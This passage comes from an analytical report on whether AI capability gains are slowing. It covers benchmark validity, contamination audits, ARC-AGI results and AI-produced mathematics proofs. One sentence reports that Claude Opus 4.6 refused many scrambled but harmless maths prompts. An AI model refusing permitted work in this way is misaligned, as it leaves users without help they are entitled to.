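where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If θ rises by the same amount every year, the chance of success on any given question follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears 100 per cent. S-shaped scores on single benchmarks are therefore what perfectly steady progress would look like.

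The index has risen almost linearly in recent years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150, a rise of about ten points a year. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167, or about 16 points a year since GPT-5. An index like this can keep rising after models reach the top scores on individual tests. If leading models had stopped improving on hard questions in 2025 or 2026, it should have flattened. It didn't, which is decent evidence against a plateau or a marked slowdown before September 2026, at least if one number can represent general ability. That depends on whether different benchmarks share a common factor.

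Epoch's straight line is consistent with METR's exponential. METR's formula for success is the same as Epoch's, with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty. A steady rise on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth in hours, so the two charts can show the same progress on different axes. The straightness of Epoch's line therefore depends on the choice of scale. A point on the index is not a fixed quantity of ability, as a kilogram is of mass, and another equally consistent scale would make the line curve up or down. A straight line also does not show where it will end.

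Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the trend more strictly than Ge and colleagues did, by fitting each curve to early data and scoring it on later models. Epoch tried eight curves on four measures. For the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score, the best choice was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, although one could have become less steep after a breakpoint. The study is therefore good evidence of a past acceleration, but it does not compare an S-curve with the alternatives.

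Epoch also warns that the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, verifiable tasks where developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The fourth, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A straight line fitted its results best, showing no acceleration. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. But we would also expect this result if the recent gains were largest on the kinds of task that developers train for.

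## The argument that benchmark scores show narrow skill

If recent gains are largest on the tasks that developers train for, rising scores may reflect that training more than general ability. The AI researcher François Chollet made a general version of this objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), three years before ChatGPT was released.

Chollet argues that a test score shows how good a system is at that test, whereas general intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. Developers can raise the score with built-in knowledge or extra training data without making the system better at anything else. Scores could therefore rise for years without bringing general AI any closer. If he is right, this supports the shortfall claim but not the no-successor claim.

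### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test tasks differ from the practice tasks.

Suppose two programs learn a card game that is new to both. One reaches the level of a good club player after 50 games, the other after five million. They would do equally well in a tournament, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. That measure would rate it lower if its designers had built in a strategy guide for a very similar game, and would rate both programs lower if the tournament used only hands that closely resembled the ones they had practised.

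We rarely need to make this distinction with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learnt it, and probably could have learnt many other things. The same inference fails for a machine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the program was useless for anything except chess and similar games.

Training data can have the same effect as built-in knowledge. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations together with good responses, and handles a new situation by finding the closest stored one. With enough entries, it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. But more entries for one game would never make it better at another. He thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this. OpenAI trained a program on 45,000 years' worth of play in the video game Dota 2, and it beat top professionals.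 But within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably.

These cases show that developers can produce skill in a closed game by building and training a system for it. Chollet's argument is harder to apply to language models, because one system handles thousands of kinds of task, and developers didn't train it separately for most of them. In 2019 he allowed that later methods might generalise better, but said that high scores alone could not prove it.

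Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is also open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) describes efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but probably not the whole of it. Researchers apply the definition through ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet designed for the purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI may measure a knack for that kind of puzzle rather than efficient learning. Chollet himself says that other definitions may be equally valid.

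This report defines general AI by what work a system can do and at what cost, regardless of how it learnt to do it. If developers could give a system every skill that jobs require, they would reach general AI even if the system lacked the kind of intelligence Chollet has in mind. But much work is particular to one firm or project, and it keeps changing. A system that needed a million examples for each new task would be too expensive to replace many people. So even for someone who rejects Chollet's definition of intelligence, his argument still matters as a claim about cost.

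### How well benchmarks measure what they name

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A reasoning test has low construct validity if a system can pass it by recalling facts.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of the problem so far. The team, led by the Oxford Internet Institute, searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 specialists examined the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. Most of these papers (78 per cent) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when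 comparing models.

One of their examples shows how a reasonable choice of questions can mislead. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. We therefore can't tell from a high AIME score whether a model can cope with awkward numbers.

The review is better evidence of careless design than of misleading scores, since a badly documented test can still predict useful things. The count also gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as a famous one. The judgements were fairly subjective too. When two specialists read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

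Comparing scores across tests gives more direct evidence. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests with the same stated purpose ranked the models similarly. The accuracy rankings from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A typical BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A model might say John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, so a higher BBQ score may reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

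### Contamination and rewritten questions

Even a well-designed test can mislead if its questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data, a problem called contamination. Developers try to prevent it by searching their data for long runs of words that also occur in the test and deleting the matches. Outsiders rarely have access to the data, so they use indirect methods, such as measuring the probability a model assigns to the exact wording of the test, checking whether it does better on the original wording than on a paraphrase, or prompting it to reproduce a question from memory. The most convincing method is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score falls.

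Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The company Scale AI paid people to write 1,205 new problems, known as GSM1k, without help from any language model. To check that the two sets matched, the researchers showed other people four old problems and one new one and asked them to pick the odd one out. They chose correctly 22 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones.

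Accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, as we would expect if they had partly memorised it. But the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model whose accuracy fell by 6 per cent, still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues thought the leading models might have done well because of cleaner training data or better reasoning. They leaned towards reasoning, because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while all its smaller ones did, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for only one of its models.

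Five months later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) used the same benchmark to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of the benchmark's questions into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and adding conditions to a problem lowered them even more.

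Chance can explain part of the variation they report. The gap between the best and worst of the 50 versions was about 12 points for one model and 15 for another, which they took as a sign of fragile reasoning. A model with an independent 85 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would show a gap of about 16 points by luck alone. The drops in average score are more informative, and for GPT-4o the drop was negligible.

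In their most striking experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a sentence to maths problems that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65 per cent for the worst, and showing models eight worked versions of the same problem first usually didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason in the formal sense.

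Newer models mostly cope with such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems and applied seven kinds of change at increasing strength. Only the performance of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when distracting context was added. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or interleaving two problems, and gave the models instructions for undoing the scrambling. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled prompts. Open-weight models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54 per cent.

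This experiment only partly repeats the 2024 studies, because the AIME problems were already public and a model that unscrambled one could in principle have reproduced a memorized answer. It shows that the best models can handle strange formatting, but not that they can solve new problems.

Some evidence points the other way. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition to explain how models solve mathematics problems, had experts reword problems without changing the answers, exploiting mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions. On one problem, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 70 to 20 per cent. This is a single example, chosen to show that such rewording can lower accuracy, so it does not show how often that would happen.

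Together, these studies count against the idea that leading models only repeat memorised answers. They count less against Chollet's argument, because a system could have learned to solve school arithmetic problems in general, including new ones, from a huge number of similar examples.

### OpenAI's audits of two programming tests

Contamination is harder to avoid in tests built from public code. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming ability, contains 500 bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to fix each bug, and hidden tests from the original project check whether the fix works. The human fixes are on the internet, along with years of discussion about them.

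In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and that they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for fixes for bugs that the description left out.

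OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem in at least some cases. Gemini did this for one problem from its ID number alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description left out, and identified the later version of the software that had introduced the parameter.

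The two defects push scores in opposite directions. The audited group contains about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If no legitimate solution could pass them, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so the apparent slowdown may have come from the test rather than from the models. Contamination lets scores rise without any gain in ability. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, also rates it "Flawed".

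OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder test on which leading models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of that test, estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

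The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound. The leading model scored 80.3 per cent, or 587 passes, so it must have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. Lax tests that accept incomplete repairs could explain up to 69 of those passes. The remaining passes, at least 36, must have come from tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. The model may have guessed the hidden requirements from the project's conventions, as a good programmer can, or it may have seen them in training.

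These audits are a good reason to ignore small differences between scores on either benchmark, but contamination is too small to account for all of the improvement in programming. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon drops from 12 hours to about seven without METR's public tasks. Even if contamination explains that whole drop, it would cancel less than one of the more than seven doublings since GPT-4. METR's private tasks protect against leaked answers, but not against heavy training on the same type of work.

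### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

One way to avoid contamination is to test models on puzzles that a program can generate at any size. Apple researchers used such puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) to test reasoning models. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 10 need 1,023.

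The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They also wrote out less reasoning when a puzzle became too hard, although they had room for more. The paper treats this as a limit on their ability to reason.

Critics replied that a model could fail the experiment even if it understood the puzzle, because listing thousands of moves takes so much text that the model may run out of space or stop early. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models instead wrote a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that some of the starting positions Apple used had no solution.

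Apple's team had a good answer to the claim that the models ran out of output space. The models failed well within the limit, and their first wrong move came early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks. But this doesn't show that they failed to understand the puzzle, because even a small chance of error on each move adds up quickly. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would finish seven disks on 28 per cent of its attempts, eight disks on 8 per cent, and ten disks almost never, so its performance would appear to collapse even though it was equally reliable at every step.

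The program-writing test is also weaker than it looks. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and its solution is only a few lines long. A model that writes those lines may have worked them out or remembered them, which is the question Chollet raises. An unfamiliar puzzle with no published method would have been a better test of reasoning. The dispute does show that the reasoning models of 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures themselves and much better when they could write a program to do it. Since software tools are part of current techniques, this weakness alone is little reason to expect a long stall.

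### Why scores on different tests rise together

A model's rank on one benchmark is closely related to its rank on others. This is probably the best reply to Chollet, because the ranks would be only weakly related if benchmarks measured separate skills that developers trained for one at a time.

Desai and colleagues sorted their capability benchmarks into groups such as knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. If these were distinct abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. Summarisation was the only capability that was distinct from the others.

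The researchers also analysed individual answers, taking two benchmarks at a time. For each pair, they fitted a simpler version of the formula behind Epoch's index twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then predicted a fifth of the answers, which they had held back, and scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using two abilities instead of one improved the AUC by only 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. Knowledge and reasoning were therefore no easier to tell apart than two tests of reasoning.

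The method can detect distinct traits when they exist. Some safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others measure whether it refuses harmless ones. Pairing the two kinds gave an improvement of 0.062, the largest of any combination.

Principal component analysis summarises this sort of pattern in one number. The starting point is a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, and reports how much of the total variation it captures. In the simplest case, where every pair among n benchmarks has the same correlation r, that share is

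(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

With 17 unrelated benchmarks, the share is 6 per cent. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.6, the share is 62 per cent, and a single number describes each model fairly well. Desai and colleagues cite Burnell and colleagues for a dominant dimension of this kind, which may drive scores on many benchmarks whatever their stated subject. Epoch's index relies on the same pattern when it assigns each model a single ability.

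This is strong evidence against the crudest version of the narrow-skill argument, in which models learn a separate set of tricks for each benchmark, but much weaker evidence that they have a general ability in Chollet's sense. A richer school tends to get better results in both French and chemistry because it spends more on both, even though learning French doesn't help with chemistry. Similarly, a developer with more money trains a larger network on more data in every field that the benchmarks cover, so scores would rise together even if the network learnt each skill separately.

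This explanation is more plausible because the open models in the study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. With such large differences in size, the biggest models would beat the smallest on almost any test. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024, but both groups mix small models with large ones.

Some of the agreement between tests also comes from their format. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared way of answering and marking predicted similar rankings more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than a shared subject did (0.138). Every task in the study took a single exchange, so the results can't show whether the common factor extends to projects that last for days.

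Chollet compared the common factor with physical fitness in his 2019 paper. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so we could calculate a general fitness score from their results. That score would be real and useful, but a high score wouldn't mean that someone could survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, a factor calculated from existing benchmarks describes the abilities that those benchmarks measure. If they all leave out an ability, such as learning from experience after release, we can't use the factor to judge whether models are getting better at it.

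### Evidence that would separate general ability from broad training

The simplest way to decide between the two explanations is to predict the results of a test that nobody has trained for. After a group of models has been released, researchers could write a test in a field with no commercial value and little written material, and forecast each model's score from its position on the common factor. If the factor reflects general ability, the forecasts should be about right. If it reflects broad training, the scores should be lower than forecast, especially for models whose developers put the most effort into the usual tests. GSM1k was not such a test, because it was so similar to GSM8k. WeirdML V2, the only measure in Epoch's study on which progress did not speed up, is closer to one, and its results mildly favor the broad training explanation.

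Measuring how much practice a model needs would address Chollet's definition more directly. Researchers would teach several models the same unfamiliar task, giving them 1, 10, 100 and then 1,000 examples, and record how many each needed to reach a fixed standard. If the common factor reflects general ability, models that rank higher on it should need far fewer examples. If it mostly reflects broad training, those models should need a good deal fewer on tasks close to the training data but hardly any fewer on remote ones. The result would also show whether adapting a system to the peculiarities of a new job is becoming cheaper.

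A cheaper check needs no new models, because Desai and colleagues have published their data. Anyone could recalculate the correlations for models of similar size and training compute. If the common factor almost disappears, it was mainly a measure of resources. If it remains strong, something other than scale makes some models better in every subject, though that could still be better training data for each one.

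Developers control the training, so they could resolve more of this question by experiment. They could train two otherwise identical networks, leaving one field, say chemistry, out of the data for one of them. They could then give both the same chemistry textbook and measure how quickly the network trained without chemistry caught up. They could also apply reinforcement learning to mathematics alone and measure the change in law, history and planning. Large gains in those subjects would be hard to attribute to subject-specific training, since the reinforcement learning would have covered only mathematics. If only mathematics improved, developers would have to train each remaining skill separately, and each would need its own training data and a reliable way of marking answers.

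## Tests built from unfamiliar problems

Anyone can write a problem that was not in the training data, whereas few people can repeat a developer's training run with chemistry left out. A model that solves such a problem can't be recalling it from training. Practice on similar exercises also helps much less than it can on an ordinary benchmark, so a good score is better evidence that the model can learn something new.

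A test stays unfamiliar only until people know its format. Developers can then generate thousands of similar problems and train on those. They can also raise a model's score by having it attempt each problem many times, or by building software around the model that contains a person's strategy for the test. All of this has happened with ARC-AGI, the puzzle series that Chollet began in 2019.

### Grid puzzles

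An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells wide and 30 high. Every pair follows the same hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. Language models receive the colours as numbers. The invented puzzle below is much smaller than the real ones. In it, 0 is an empty cell, 3 is green, 5 is grey and 6 is magenta, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Before | After |
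|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 6 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 3 6 |
| Example 2 | 6 0 0 / 0 0 3 / 5 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 6 0 0 / 5 0 3 |
| Test | 0 3 0 / 0 6 0 / 6 0 0 | ? |

Both examples fit the rule that coloured cells fall until they reach the floor or another cell. The first example alone might also suggest that green cells move down two rows, but in the second the green cell moves down only one row, and a magenta cell moves too, stopping just above the grey one. In the test grid, the magenta cell in the middle column drops to the bottom row and the green one lands on top of it, which gives 0 0 0 / 0 3 0 / 6 6 0. The next puzzle would have a different rule.

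Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format that came out in March 2025. More than 400 untrained people tried the second set to make sure every puzzle was solvable.

ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for years. The winning program in a 2020 competition searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles. The best competition entry of 2024 solved 53.5 per cent. Language models did badly until they began to reason at length before answering. When OpenAI's o3 did well in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) advised readers to update all their intuitions about what AI could do. By July 2026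 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster. The first row of the table comes from eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'*, the December figures from ARC Prize, the next two from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), and the last from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

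| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | $0.004 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's software, running on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| By June 2026 | Search system running on GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – |

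The two most expensive entries show how much heavy search can raise a score. In a separate run on the 120 public puzzles, the search system made 2,216 successful calls to GPT-5.2, about 18 per puzzle, and scored some 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro. A person who needed 18 attempts would impress us less than one who needed two. But search explains only why some records came a few months early. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90 per cent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, at a cost per task that Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls negligible.

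Training on look-alike puzzles is a more serious problem. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two tests, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given a grid of bare numbers, referred in its reasoning to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the right colours for ARC puzzles, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours. This shows that the model was trained on many ARC puzzles, which is unsurprising since hundreds are public, but not that Google generated millions more.

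Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives better evidence of what such training can do. The company trained a small network, with 75 million parameters, only on ARC data. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on a single chip. The network solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. It can't write a letter or add up a bill, so a score in the seventies on ARC-AGI-1 does not require general ability.

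### The interactive third version

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out what the keys do and how to win by experimenting, and then plan a route to the goal. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

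The designers tried to make the games difficult to prepare for. They left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both with half the code that two separate programs would need. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The private ones are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so that practising on the public games helps less.

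A level's score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15,

where h is the human baseline and a is the AI's number of actions. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Reasoning between moves costs nothing. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game the AI needs, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, but not how much computation it needs.

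Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. "Humans can solve 100 per cent" therefore means that some people could solve each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. For each level, h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate fits the selection rule better than Alberto's remark that people reliably score above 90.

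When the test launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading models, at 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in the summer, and Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July.

Some of the early failures were due to the harness, the test software that controls what a model sees, which tools it can use and what it retains between moves. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth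 as much output.

These settings contain no information about the games, but other harnesses do. A harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0 on another game with or without it. Much of the skill behind the 97.1 per cent came from the researchers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses designed for the benchmark and accepts general settings available to every customer.

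Keeping a test's games private doesn't rule out that a model was trained on similar ones. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format had become public, and Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, suspects that training on similar games explains part of its ARC-AGI-3 score. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that a single weak game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Training on similar games and better general reasoning probably both played a part,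 but results from a few games aren't enough to measure how much each contributed.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same 55 semi-private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, at $18,817.

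The Standard harness treats every company's model alike. It provides everything the model needs to solve the game, but the model has to write down anything it will use later. The Provider Adapter lets Astra use the memory features that OpenAI built for it, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

The amount of reasoning affected Astra's score far less than what the model retained. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, it scored higher with no reasoning (35.2 per cent) than with a little (17.5 per cent). A likely explanation is that with reasoning switched off, the model does more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, than in the hidden reasoning, which is lost.

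The right score for comparing models is 62.7, which is far above Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the launch coverage, including its own, instead compared 99.9 with 7.8, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The 99.9 is more relevant to the question of a long stall, because current techniques include software used alongside the model. Any developer can use these memory features, and a company using Astra would have no reason to delete its reasoning after every step.

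OpenAI says that Astra has saturated the benchmark. Its launch post quotes Kamradt, who said that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That comparison comes from the Provider Adapter, where Astra used about half as many actions per level as the baseline. ARC Prize calls the result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI is lacking. ARC Prize's main reason is that the games are small worlds with fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of real life.

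This caution seems right, but the result is still evidence against a plateau. Before launch, the foundation expected that AI would still need more actions than people even once it could finish the games. That difference lasted about half a year, and the foundation now reports that a leading model usually needs no more actions than people do once it has understood how a game works.

Astra, like Opus 5, came out after the format was public, so OpenAI could have trained it on similar games. A low score on Witness or another private set would strengthen that suspicion. Astra is also expensive. Its better run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses. On these games, Astra needs less experience than people do but costs more than 25 times as much. Costs on the earlier ARC tests fell quickly, but for now Astra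 does not meet the "competitive cost" condition for general AI.

### Problems whose answers nobody had

Mathematics offers another kind of unfamiliar problem. FrontierMath Tier 4, on which OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent, consists of unpublished problems whose writers know the answers. Known answers make marking easy, but they could leak, and someone has already solved every problem in the test. The solution to an open problem can't have leaked, because nobody has found it yet.

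Epoch AI has tried this with 68 problems from the large collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two. With so few problems, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 10 per cent. Even so, the failures are as informative as the successes, because Epoch chose the problems before anyone knew which ones AI would solve. A low rate is also unsurprising, since mathematicians had failed to solve these problems too.

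Announcements by AI companies usually lack such a denominator. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two of the most prominent. In August, Anthropic reported a partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis, which states that certain special points of a function, its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. The best previous proof had shown this for about 42 per cent of them, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to more than 66 per cent. The confirmation is strong, since mathematicians read and condensed the argument, Lean (a program that checks proofs step by step) accepted it, and a later, independent proof reached the same bounds by a different method.

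In September, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had spent 88 hours producing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The claimed result is that a solution can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Lean also accepted this proof, but people still have to check that the formal statement in Lean matches the claim in the 166-page report. That review was incomplete when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in late September, and the first two follow-up papers by other researchers assumed the construction was correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, said that it "has apparently been settled".

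The problem was also more familiar than it sounds. Two mathematicians working with AI tools had just proved similar breakdowns for related equations. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says it found no influence from his prompts. An unsolved problem may be one step away from published methods, in which case solving it takes less originality than its age suggests.

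In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many contain Lean proofs, which outsiders can rerun, and the company warns that the others could contain errors. The manuscripts can't all be counted as confirmed results until specialists have read them, and the total doesn't show how many problems the model failed to solve.

Even so, the confirmed part shows that AI can do more than repeat answers it has seen. It doesn't show whether the skill is narrow, because mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. In its spring 2026 paper, the ARC Prize Foundation argued that reasoning models succeed only where they know enough about the field and the answer can be checked exactly. Both conditions hold for these proofs. The second also holds at least partly for ARC-AGI-3, since a computer can tell when a level is won.

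### A forecast tied to ARC-AGI-2

In April 2025 a forum author predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. The first reason he gave was that leading models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which are easy for people. In the comments, he said that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 would show incremental progress towards AGI. If several years passed without one, he would conclude that progress was slow or absent. He added that even a score of 100 per cent would not show that a system was AGI.

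When he wrote this, no model had reached 5 per cent. Within 15 months, Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent. The failure he described did not happen, and the high score came at the fast end of the range he had allowed for. He recorded no change of mind in the post, and its only dated edit, from the same month, added footnotes.

His rule didn't oblige him to drop the forecast, but it did oblige him to become less sure of it. If failure would have made slow progress more likely, success must make it less likely, because today's probability is an average over the two results:

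P(slow) = P(slow | high score) × P(high score) + P(slow | no high score) × P(no high score).

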